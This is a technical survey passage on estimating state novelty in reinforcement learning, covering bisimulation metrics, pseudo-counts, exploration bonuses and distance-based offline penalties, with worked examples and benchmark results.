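Any plan for moving probability from P(s, a) to P(t, a) pairs next states s′ with next states t′. The difference between the two averages is the average of Vₙ(s′) − Vₙ(t′) over these pairs, which is at most the average of dₙ(s′, t′). The smallest value of that last average over all plans is W, so the difference is at most W. The right-hand side is then at most dₙ₊₁(s, t), and letting n go to infinity gives the result.

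The value of a new state s is at least V*(t) − d(s, t) for any logged state t. An offline learner that knew V*(t) could therefore use d(s, t) as a valid penalty in units of return, with no multiplier β to tune. But calculating d(s, t) requires the rewards and next states at s, which the learner lacks when s is unfamiliar.

The bound also works in one direction only, so two states can be far apart and still have the same value. For example, at γ = 0.9, a state that gives a single reward of 1 now has the same value as a state that gives a single reward of 1.11 one step later, but the distance between them is 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2.

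### Learned versions: DBC and MICo

In practice, the computation needed for the exact metric grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, according to *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021). The maximum over actions is also hard to compute when actions are continuous. The metric bounds differences only in optimal values, and a given policy may behave differently in two bisimilar states and so earn different returns. Castro's 2020 on-policy version replaces the maximum with the average rewards and transitions under one policy π, and it bounds differences in that policy's value.

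Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) learns features whose distances match this on-policy metric. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder h on pairs of recorded transitions i and j with the loss

( ‖h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

The first term adds up the absolute differences between features. P̂ is a learned dynamics model that predicts a normal distribution over the next state's features. The W₂ variant of the transport distance has a simple formula for normal distributions, based on their means and covariances, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve a transport problem. It updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn.

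On simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a method that learns to reconstruct images generally did best. When videos played in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. In a simulated highway task, DBC's car covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier representation method. But DeepMDP's crashes were milder, with an average intensity of 1,958 compared with 2,673 for DBC.

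The reward in that task shows how much the metric depends on the chosen weights. The reward is 1 per metre of progress, minus 0.0001 per newton-second of collision impulse. A one-tonne car that hits a wall at 36 km/h and stops receives an impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds, so the immediate penalty equals the reward for one metre of progress. The metric therefore gives the crash the same weight as one metre of lost progress, apart from its effect on later driving. Zhang and colleagues did not use DBC's distances to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they suggest an ensemble of dynamics models for that purpose.

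MICo avoids both the transport problem and the dynamics model by drawing the two next states independently:

U(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ E[U(s′, t′)]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for a pair of states, with |r(s) − r(t)| as the reward. Standard value-learning algorithms can therefore learn U from sampled transitions. Castro and colleagues proved that U still bounds differences in the policy's value.

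With independent draws, a state can have a positive distance from itself. If two copies of the robot start on the ramp without a rail, exactly one of them falls with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The ramp's distance from itself is then 0.9 × 0.18 × 10 = 1.62, more than its distance of 0.9 from the ramp with a rail. A nearest-neighbour score based on U would therefore be positive even at a logged state, because the outcome there is random, and this would mix aleatoric uncertainty into a score meant to detect missing data.

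Castro and colleagues subtract half of each state's self-distance from U, and the angles between their network's features represent this reduced distance. But the reduced distance no longer bounds value differences. For the two ramps it is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, a tenth of the true difference in value. In this example it equals the value difference multiplied by the probability of a fall, so the underestimate is worst for rare accidents. With a 1% risk, the reduced distance would be a hundredth of the value difference. On randomly generated problems, Castro and colleagues found that the reduced distance still exceeded the value difference on average, which does not rule out such cases.

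Researchers added MICo to five value-learning agents, and it improved all five across 60 Atari games. Those scores measure how well the features support control, but do not show whether the distances would flag an unfamiliar screen.

### A learned distance as an offline penalty

Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, did use a behavioural distance as a novelty score. A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between different points. Theirs compares state-action pairs, which suits offline learning because the danger lies in untried actions:

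d(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ E[d(s₁′, a′; s₂′, a′)]

The average is over random actions a′, with the same action taken in both next states. Two state-action pairs are close if they give the same immediate reward and taking random actions afterwards would give similar rewards. The theory covers only deterministic environments.

The method, PLOFF, trains one network to represent state-action pairs and another to represent states. Before policy learning starts, it finds the nearest logged neighbours of every logged state. During training, it looks up the current state's neighbours and takes the smallest distance D between the proposed action and the actions logged there. It adds multiples of a bonus, Q(s, a) · exp(−βD), to the value target and the policy's objective. With Q = 50 and β = 0.5, the bonus is 50 at a logged pair and 18 at a distance of 2. The bonus rewards closeness instead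 of penalizing distance, and it works only if values are positive, because a negative Q would make it push the policy away from the data. PLOFF avoids this problem by rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1.

Staying near the data greatly affects average D4RL scores, but learning the distance has little effect on these tasks. CQL, in the last row, lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without measuring distance.

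| Method | Running robots (12 datasets) | Robotic hand (12 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Bonus with plain Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| PLOFF | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |

PLOFF's whole advantage over Euclidean distance on the hand tasks comes from one dataset, in which an expert hand moves a ball. PLOFF scored 107.0 there and the Euclidean version 77.3. On the other 11 datasets, the Euclidean version was slightly ahead, at 40.0 against 39.4. The inputs in these tasks are joint positions and speeds, so there is no irrelevant visual background to ignore. Dadashi and colleagues expect images to require a learned distance, but they did not test this.

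Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a distance from predicted next states and leave rewards out. An encoder turns a state-action pair into a short code z, and a decoder predicts the mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z) of the next state. The length of a small step in z is the amount by which it changes these predictions:

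length² = ‖change in μ‖² + ‖change in σ‖²

The distance between two codes is the length of the shortest curve that joins them. If z is a single number, with μ = 3z and σ = 1 + 4z, then the codes 0 and 1 are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. This is a Riemannian metric, in which the length of a step depends on where it is taken.

GELATO trains a policy inside the learned dynamics model and reduces each reward by a multiple of the average distance to the five nearest logged pairs. It is only partly a single-model method, since it uses an ensemble of decoders to capture epistemic uncertainty. Finding the shortest curves makes it about five times slower than using the decoder's variance as the penalty.

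GELATO earned a higher return than the published results of MOPO, which penalizes rewards with an ensemble, on seven of nine D4RL datasets. It beat a variant of itself that uses Euclidean distance between codes on eight. Its largest lead over MOPO was on medium Walker2d data, where GELATO returned 1,269, MOPO 518 and the Euclidean variant 312. But on Hopper data from a mixture of medium and expert policies, it returned only 574, while plain imitation of the data returned 3,907. In simulated traffic, with only five recorded episodes per dataset, GELATO clearly outperformed both the ensemble penalty and the Euclidean variant. Tennenholtz and Mannor attribute this to the geometry of the task. In a grid of four rooms, their distance followed the route through the doorways, while Euclidean distance between codes did not.

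This distance ignores rewards, so it doesn't merge two states just because neither has been rewarded. But if the next state is an image, visual details such as wallpaper affect the distance again. The decoder learned its predictions from the logged data. If its output happens to be constant across a region without data, every curve inside that region has length zero.

### Collapse, explosion and missing data

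Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed that sparse rewards can make an on-policy metric collapse. If transitions are deterministic and the states follow the policy's long-run distribution, averaging the metric's equation over all pairs gives

average distance = average reward difference / (1 − γ)

Suppose one state in 1,000 gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two randomly chosen states then differ in reward with probability 0.002, and with γ = 0.99 the average distance is 0.2, although distances can be as large as 100. If the policy has never found a reward, every distance is zero, and the features can shrink to a single point that carries no information about the state.

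Learned features can also grow without bound. If the dynamics model predicts features that are farther apart than the real ones, the training targets grow, the encoder spreads its features to match, and the next predictions spread further. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the length of feature vectors at half the largest possible distance. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for transitions that the model predicts badly and train the features so that the agent's action can be predicted from them.

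They tested the repairs on a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC failed, while the capped version and an agent without a bisimulation loss succeeded. When they added many irrelevant random inputs, the agent without the loss also failed, but the version with the cap and the extra reward still solved the task. On a noisy mountain-car task, neither the cap nor the extra reward was enough on its own.

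Offline data cause a different error. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the training error can be zero on every logged pair while the distances are wrong. In their example, two logged states have a reward of zero, and the log contains nothing about what follows their next states. A network can assign a distance C to the logged pair and C/γ to the next pair. The equation then holds exactly, since C = 0 + γ · C/γ, even if the true distance is zero. Setting both distances to zero also satisfies the equation, even if one path ends in a fall just after the recording stops, and this mistake is more dangerous for a novelty score. The logged transitions leave the distances undetermined, just as they left the value undetermined in the Gaussian process example of the bridge.

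Zang and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is an asymmetric loss that penalizes underestimates of the distance more than overestimates. When the asymmetry is taken to its limit in deterministic environments, the loss relies only on pairs of actions in the log. The second repair is for SimSR, a method that represents distances as angles between features, and multiplies rewards by 1 − γ. SimSR's distances cannot exceed 1, but its unscaled training targets can reach 100 times the reward range at γ = 0.99. SimSR failed on almost every D4RL dataset they tried without this scaling. Scaling the rewards brought it level with the base algorithm, which used no learned representation, and adding the asymmetric loss improved it further. The two repairs raised SimSR's score by 37 to 187 points on seven of eight image datasets and left it almost unchanged on the eighth. Neither repair can recover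 what happened after a recording stopped.

Researchers are still working on these defects. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists explosion, collapse and the assumption of normally distributed transitions as weaknesses of DBC. The on-policy metric also compares rewards only after averaging them over the policy's actions. Suppose a policy turns left or right with equal probability. A state that gives a reward of 1 only for left and a state that gives a reward of 1 only for right both average 0.5. If their next states match, the metric puts them at distance zero, although the best action differs. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute some failures to distinguish states to an imprecise definition of the reward gap. They start from a measure on state-action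 pairs and adapt the weights of the reward and next-state terms during training. They test representation learning on simulated control and manipulation tasks. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) applies a bisimulation metric to exploration, where a wrong distance usually does less harm than in a gate.

### Consequences never yet rewarded

A behavioural metric learns which differences matter from the same data whose limits it has to detect. Suppose the log contains thousands of safe trips up the ramp with the rail and five trips up the ramp without it. If each trip without the rail carries a 10% risk of a fall, there is a 59% chance that all five were safe. In that case the rewards and next states match exactly, and the learned distance between the ramps should be zero. The metric then pools the five trips with the thousands of others, whereas a visit count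 that kept the ramps separate would still give the one without a rail a score of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

If every trip in the log has the rail, the encoder has to extrapolate to trips without it. Its loss doesn't require it to keep the 100 pixels that show the rail, because they never varied in a way that affected reward. Spectral normalization could force the encoder to keep those pixels by limiting how far features can collapse. But the same constraint would also keep the wallpaper, while an exact bisimulation metric requires both wallpapers to map to the same point, so no encoder can fully satisfy both requirements.

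More driving would eventually reveal the risk of falling, but not harms that the reward leaves out. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect the features DBC learns for walking to carry over to running but not to picking up objects, since objects don't affect a reward for walking. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

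The direct evidence is thin and mixed. When Dadashi and colleagues added random noise to logged states or actions, the learned distance from the originals grew with the noise, as a novelty score should. But in a small maze with a single rewarded square, their metric tended to merge states far from the reward, which they acknowledge can happen when rewards are sparse or data coverage is limited. Neither they nor Tennenholtz and Mannor measured how often a gate based on their distance would miss a dangerous state.

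Dropping the reward from the distance removes one cause of merging. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a distance from what the agent can control, now and later. This distance could separate ice from asphalt before any penalty for sliding, if the log contains both. It would not help with the missing rail if the robot had steered normally on every trip without a rail.

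With only the log of safe trips, a pixel gate sensitive enough to stop the robot for the missing rail also stops it for the wallpaper, and a behavioural gate may not stop it for either. To make the robot stop only for the missing rail, the engineer has to add information about falls, for example by simulating them or by penalizing the robot for driving close to an unprotected edge.

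## Exploration experiments: estimating how often a state has been visited

A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, does not depend on how earlier trips turned out, whereas a behavioural metric does. But the delivery robot's camera hardly ever records the same image twice, so almost every count would be 0 or 1. Pseudo-counts avoid this by also counting visits to similar states. Researchers have tested such estimates mainly as exploration bonuses in video games.

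### From probabilities to counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived the pseudo-count from a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state now, and ρ′ the probability that the model would give the same state after training on it once more. If the model behaves as though it had counted N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ in total, then

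ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.10 and ρ′ is 0.11. The pseudo-count is then 0.10 × 0.89/0.01 = 8.9 visits out of 89, and one more visit makes it 9.9 out of 90, which is 0.11. If ρ′ were only 0.101, the pseudo-count would be 89.9 visits out of 899. A score based only on the density before the visit would be the same in both cases, because ρ is 0.10 in both. The pseudo-count differs because it also depends on how much one more observation changes the model's estimate, and that change is smaller when the model has been trained on more data.

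The density model must output proper probabilities, and the agent must train it exactly once on each visit. The model must also be learning-positive, meaning that observing a state again never lowers that state's probability, because otherwise the formula would give a negative count. Finally, the model must learn at the right speed. For example, if a simple model moves every probability a fraction α of the way towards the latest observation, its pseudo-count is ρ(1 − α)/α. After a million observations, a state with ρ = 0.1 has a true count of about 100,000, and the pseudo-count matches this if α shrinks like 1/n, where n is now the number of observations. If α shrinks like n^(−2/3), the pseudo-count is only about 1,000. With a constant α of 0.01, it stays at 9.9 however long the agent continues.

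Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew on average in proportion to the real count. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts. By the end, the real counts were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts didn't match the ratio between these real counts. An engineer tuning an exploration bonus can correct for an error in scale by changing the multiplier, but a rule that stops a robot in any state with fewer than ten visits would need the scale to be right.

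### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of exploration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely earns points. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to the rewards of a double DQN, and computed N̂ from CTS, a simple density model of shrunken greyscale images. Within 50 million frames the agent had learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points.

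The researchers had also changed the learning rule. They mixed the usual Bellman target with the return the agent went on to collect, which spreads a rare reward along the whole path at once. They report that this helped even without the bonus.

Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The network trained most robustly at a constant learning rate, but the theory requires learning to slow down. The researchers kept the constant rate and instead shrank the measured change in log probability:

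N̂ = 1/(exp(0.1 · n^(−1/2) · (log ρ′ − log ρ)) − 1)

They also replaced any negative change with zero, because a neural network is not reliably learning-positive. In the example above, log ρ′ − log ρ is 0.095, which gives a count of 10 without the shrinking factor. After 10,000 frames the factor is 0.001, and the same change gives a count of about 10,500, which is more than the number of frames so far. The result depends heavily on a schedule the researchers chose for its game scores, so it is no longer a literal estimate of visits.

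The PixelCNN agent still reached a higher maximum score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 games. Both agents far outscored a plain DQN on Montezuma's Revenge. However, the plain DQN did not use the mixed learning rule, which Ostrovski and colleagues found helps a lot when rewards are very sparse, so the comparison with DQN may overstate what the counts contributed.

### Counting hash codes

*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) counts visits without a density model. Its simplest method converts each state into a code of k bits and counts how often each code occurs. Each bit records which side of a random plane through the origin the state lies on. Two states at an angle θ agree on a given bit with probability 1 − θ/180°, so the number of bits determines how similar two states must be to share a count. States one degree apart have the same code 91% of the time with 16 bits, 24%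 with 256 and 6% with 512.

The best code length depended on the game. On Frostbite, the average score rose from 3,326 with 16 bits to 4,683 with 256, then fell to 1,117 with 512, well below the 2,869 the same agent scored without a bonus. Tang and colleagues explain that the longest code picked up trivial details of the image, so every state seemed new and equally worth exploring. On Venture, the longest code scored highest and the shortest scored zero.

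The pixel codes scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and colleagues then built a code by hand from the game's memory, including the room number and the player's position, and the agent averaged 5,661 points. When they added the enemies' positions, which a player needs in order to dodge them, the average fell to 1,672. The agent could now collect bonuses by watching enemies move from a distance, and it neglected to enter new rooms. Replacing the enemies' positions with random numbers raised the average to 3,112.

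### The Atari re-evaluation

These studies used different learning algorithms and training lengths, so their scores are hard to compare. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow (an improved DQN), and trained it for 200 million frames with five random seeds. They compared CTS and PixelCNN counts with two bonuses based on prediction error. One of these, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the remaining error as the bonus. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally makes a random move.

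CTS, PixelCNN and RND all averaged close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above the baseline. The bonuses made no visible difference on six other games that Bellemare's group had classed as hard to explore, and ε-greedy was clearly ahead on Gravitar. The group had classed those games as hard because a DQN with random moves failed at them, but stronger learning algorithms did not. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by about as much.

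Taïga and colleagues tested whether different tuning or longer training would improve the bonuses' results. Researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team retuned CTS and RND on five other games, but the gains still did not carry over. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either.

The study isolates the bonus and does not reproduce each method at its best. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), notes that it left out other techniques on which RND's original score had depended. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a high score on one game as evidence of a good novelty estimate. PixelCNN is a much more capable density model than CTS, but the two did about equally well with the same learner.

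### Coin-flip counts

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimated counts directly with true ones. Their method needs no density model. Each time the agent visits a state, the algorithm flips d fair coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the state contains no information about the flips, the network's best prediction is the average of the results recorded for that state.

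The mean square of this average is 1/n after n visits. After four visits, for example, the average for one coin is 1 or −1 with probability 1/8, 0.5 or −0.5 with probability 1/2, and otherwise 0, so its mean square is 1/8 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 1/4. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the algorithm averages the squares over all d coins. With 20 coins, the estimate of 1/n for a frequently visited state still has a standard deviation of about 32% of its true value. The method works with any type of network, and the network can train on random batches of old data.

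In the test, an agent moved around a 42 × 42 grid but saw only images of it, while the researchers recorded n, the true number of visits to each cell. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses closely matched 1/√n. PixelCNN's bonus was the same for cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. RND's bonuses roughly followed the counts, with much more scatter, and fell faster than 1/√n in cells with many visits.

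The plain method makes a dangerous mistake in states with no visits, which are the states a gate depends on most. Lobel and colleagues report that for a state very different from the training data, the network's output tends to be close to 0, which corresponds to an infinite count. They correct this by adding the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its mean square is 1. If the trained part outputs 0 in a new state, the total then corresponds to a single visit. But the trained part has learned to cancel the random network in familiar states, and if this cancellation carries over to an unfamiliar state, the bonus there will again be too small. The reported accuracy figures cover visited states, so they don't measure how often this happens.

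Coin-flip counts did better than RND on six of nine simulated tasks with a robot arm and tied on one. They also did better on four of five tasks with a four-legged robot or a robotic hand. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed about equally well, as Taïga and colleagues had found. Coin-flip counts did better than RND on a more random version of the game.

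### E3B: novelty within one episode

The Atari games start in the same place every time. A delivery robot that enters a different building on each trip has a different problem, because what it saw in one lobby may be irrelevant to the next. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, introduced E3B for such environments. Its bonus is the square of the feature-covariance score, computed only from the current episode:

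b = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

The sum covers the states so far in this episode, and C returns to λI when the next one begins.

Inverting C from scratch at every step would be slow, since the work grows with the cube of the number of features, which was typically between 256 and 1,024. A new state adds only the single term φφᵀ, so E3B uses a rank-one update of the inverse:

C⁻¹ ← C⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + b), where u = C⁻¹φ

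The computation now grows with the square of the number of features, and Henaff and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up. Suppose asphalt has features (1, 0), gravel has (0, 1), and λ is 0.1, as in their experiments. The first asphalt state of an episode gets a bonus of 10. The update then lowers the corresponding entry of C⁻¹ from 10 to 10 − 100/11 = 0.91, so the second asphalt state gets 0.91 and the third gets 0.48, while the first gravel state still gets 10.

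The features come from an inverse dynamics model. An encoder φ and a second network g learn together to work out which action the agent took between two successive states, with the loss

−log p(a | g(φ(s), φ(s′)))

Training encourages the encoder to keep the shift between two camera frames, because that shift shows that the robot turned left. The encoder can drop clouds moving overhead because they carry no information about the steering, but for the same reason it can also drop a missing guard rail, which matters for safety.

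Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games with a new map in every episode. Nine tasks require navigation and seven require skills such as finding and using a magic wand. Over five random seeds, E3B beat every alternative on all three of the researchers' summary measures. It did significantly worse when it used random features or features from the policy network, and when C covered the agent's whole lifetime.

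E3B in its original form is unsuitable as a gate because it resets every episode. Each trip begins with C = λI, so even the most familiar street would trigger an alarm at first, and an unfamiliar surface would soon stop triggering one. A gate needs the lifetime version, which explored less well.

### A clock that makes every state new

MiniHack also shows how much a count depends on what the algorithm counts. Each observation contains a map of symbols, a list of statistics such as the player's position, and a text message. Henaff and colleagues varied the input to NovelD, an earlier method that gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state within an episode. The original version counts whole observations. Because the statistics include a clock, nearly every observation is new, and the method failed on 14 of the 16 tasks. Counting only part of the observation helped, but the right part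 differed between tasks:

| What determines the bonus | Navigation tasks | Skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Player's position | excellent | failed on all |
| Text message | failed on most | very good |
| Map of symbols | solved some | poor |
| E3B's learned features | good | good |

Picking up a wand produces a new message but does not change the player's position, so a position count gives the agent no reason to try it. In many of the navigation tasks, by contrast, the only message is that the player has walked into a wall.

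Small changes to a task could reverse the result. Counting symbol maps worked in a series of rooms with open doors but failed when the doors started closed. Opening a door changes a symbol on the map, so every position the player revisits afterwards counts as new. Five doors have 32 combinations of open and closed, so there can be up to 32 times as many states to count.

E3B's features can have this problem too. The skill tasks normally offer 78 actions, many of which are useless but produce their own messages, such as the complaint that appears when the agent tries to pay and there is no shopkeeper. Because the message identifies the action, training an inverse dynamics model encourages the features to retain it, and E3B learned to collect bonuses by performing useless actions. No method solved the skill tasks until the researchers removed the irrelevant actions. The good results in the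 table therefore rely on some knowledge of each task, although the same actions were removed for every method.

The time span of the count matters as well. In a follow-up, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, counted positions either over the agent's lifetime or within each episode. The agent had to cross several rooms with lava walls, and the researchers varied the number of different maps:

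| Number of maps | Average reward, lifetime count | Average reward, episodic count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A lifetime count of positions makes the top-left corner of a new map look familiar if the agent has visited that corner on other maps. A gate built on this count would let the robot into a building it has never entered. When messages were counted instead of positions, the agent earned 0.99 with the lifetime count, even when every map was new, and 0.59 with the episodic count. Episodic counts also failed on a single map with several dead ends, where the agent had to remember between episodes which corridors it had tried. Multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's lifetime bonus improved on E3B across the same 16 MiniHack tasks.

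### Exploration work from 2025 and 2026

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) extends coin-flip counts to language models trained on preferences between responses, with new responses collected during training. The counts are of prompt-response pairs, and a coin-flip network estimates the bonus for rarely tried pairs. The paper rejects density models as impractical in this setting because of the conditions they must meet.

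DEVOTE and the predictive bisimulation metric, both from 2026, do without counts, but they too depend on which differences between states they can detect.

### Errors that a visit corrects

If the score for a harmless street is twice what it should be, an exploring robot only wastes some visits, because a bonus of 2/√n takes four times as many visits as 1/√n to fall to the same level. An offline learner that subtracts the same score as a penalty may avoid the street permanently, because its fixed dataset will never contain another visit. A gate that always stops the robot at the corner can also keep repeating a false alarm, because the robot never records the images that would lower the score unless a person drives it through and adds the trip to the log.

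Scores that are too low are more dangerous. An exploring agent may still reach the frozen pond through random moves, and in a simulator it can fall through the ice, learn from the fall and start again. An offline learner never gets that correction. If a gate fails to flag the pond during a real delivery, the first correction comes only after the accident.

Even an exploring agent corrects its mistakes only if visiting a state lowers that state's score. The clock, the moving enemies and the useless messages kept producing new states, so the bonus never ran out. When the world changes, as with the worn tyres, the bonus should rise again but cannot, because a lifetime count never falls. Lobel and colleagues list a way of forgetting frequently visited states as future work.

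## Offline benchmarks: penalizing actions far from the data

An offline learner cannot collect new data to correct a bad score, so its penalty has to be about right from the start. Several methods base the penalty on the distance between a proposed action and the logged actions. Researchers have judged these methods mainly by the trained policy's return on the D4RL benchmark.

### DARL: searching for the nearest logged actions

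Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *DARL*, start from a density estimate. Suppose the log holds m state-action pairs, and the k-th nearest of them lies at distance R from the query. A ball of radius R around the query then contains k of the m pairs, so the density there is roughly k/(m · c · Rˡ), where l is the number of dimensions and c is the volume of a ball with radius 1. The negative logarithm of this density is, apart from a constant,

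U(s, a) = l · log R

The score is therefore a nearest-neighbour distance on a logarithmic scale. In nine dimensions, doubling R adds 6.2 to the score, whether R grows from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 1 to 2.

Searching a million pairs in the original space at every training step would be slow, so DARL first uses a two-layer network to reduce each pair to fewer than ten features. The network's weights are random and fixed, because a value network's features would shift during training and no longer match the stored search index. Zhang and colleagues also point out that training for a specific objective can discard differences between inputs. Like SNGP, the random network uses residual layers with spectral normalization to preserve distances. DARL stores the features of the whole dataset in a KD-tree, which divides space into nested boxes so that a search can skip most of them. Building the tree takes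 less than a minute, and DARL then trains almost as fast as CQL.

The compression weakens the distance guarantee, which requires at least as many features as inputs. D4RL's robotic hand has 24 degrees of freedom, so with at most nine features, there are at least 15 independent ways to change its action slightly, at almost any input, without changing the features. A random network does not favour rewarded differences over others, so it loses distinctions less systematically than a trained encoder, but it can still give an unfamiliar action the same features as a familiar one.

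### From distance to a lower value

DARL trains several distributional critics, each of which predicts a set of quantiles of the return instead of a single average. To build a Bellman target, it pools the quantiles of all critics for the next state and action, sorts them and drops the largest ones, rather than subtracting U from the value. The number it drops is ηU, clipped between a minimum and a maximum.

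Suppose two critics predict five quantiles each, and the pooled list is 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17. The average is 8. If the action is near the data and DARL drops the two largest quantiles, the average falls to about 6.4. If the action is far from the data and DARL drops the five largest, the average falls to 4.8.

Distance determines how many quantiles DARL drops, but the size of the reduction also depends on how spread out the quantiles are. If both critics extrapolate a value of 20 for crossing the pond, and all ten quantiles equal 20, the average stays at 20 no matter how many DARL drops.

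The multiplier η also needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 on two datasets. Performance suffered with large values, which lowered the estimates of logged actions too, and with small ones, which left unfamiliar actions overrated.

### Tests on a gap and on noisy actions

The first test used a one-dimensional world in which the logged actions clustered around −1 and +1. DARL's score was low near both clusters and high in the gap between them. An ensemble detected unfamiliar states but scored unfamiliar actions incorrectly. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct the data, failed in the gap.

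Zhang and colleagues compared DARL with DUE, the Gaussian process method from the background section. They report that DUE handled the two clusters badly because it outputs a normal distribution, which has a single peak, but they give no error rates. This explanation is doubtful because DUE's normal distribution describes the predicted output, and its variance can still be high between two clusters of inputs. For example, a Gaussian process with data at −1 and +1, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 0.3 has a variance above 0.999 at 0. If DUE's variance was low in the gap, its learned features or length scale are more likely causes.

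The second test added normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 to logged Hopper actions. DARL's median score rose noticeably at a noise level of 0.1. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, gave similar scores at every level, and the ensemble did not detect small noise. The autoencoder worked on expert data but worked poorly on data from a mixture of policies.

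To put the methods on one scale, the researchers divided each method's median scores by its median at the lowest noise level. For a logarithmic score, this ratio depends on the unit of distance. If the median distance grows from 1.1 to 3.3, its logarithm grows 12.5-fold. In units a tenth the size, the same distances are 11 and 33, and the logarithm grows by less than 50%. The test therefore supports the claim that DARL's score rises with noise, but it doesn't show how much more sensitive DARL is than the other methods. Medians also don't show how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar actions overlap, which determines a gate's false-alarm rate.

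The estimator also did well as an anomaly detector, with a fixed threshold and no agent. On network-intrusion records, it detected 99.7% of the anomalies, and 98% of its alarms were correct. On thyroid patients' records, it detected 89% of the anomalies, but only 61% of its alarms were correct.

### A theorem that does not hold

Zhang and colleagues state that in a linear MDP, the log neighbour distance estimates the feature-covariance penalty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which would give DARL the guarantee of pessimistic value iteration. For a counterexample, suppose the features are one-dimensional and the dataset has one pair at −1 and one at +1. Their definition has no ridge term, so Λ = 1 + 1 = 2.

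| Query | Nearest-neighbour distance | Log distance | Feature-covariance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, in the gap | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, in the log | 0 | −∞ | 0.71 |
| 3, outside | 2 | 0.69 | 2.12 |

The two scores rank the first two queries in opposite orders, so no multiplier β can make the rankings match. Outside the data, the scores rise together, which may be why the link looks plausible.

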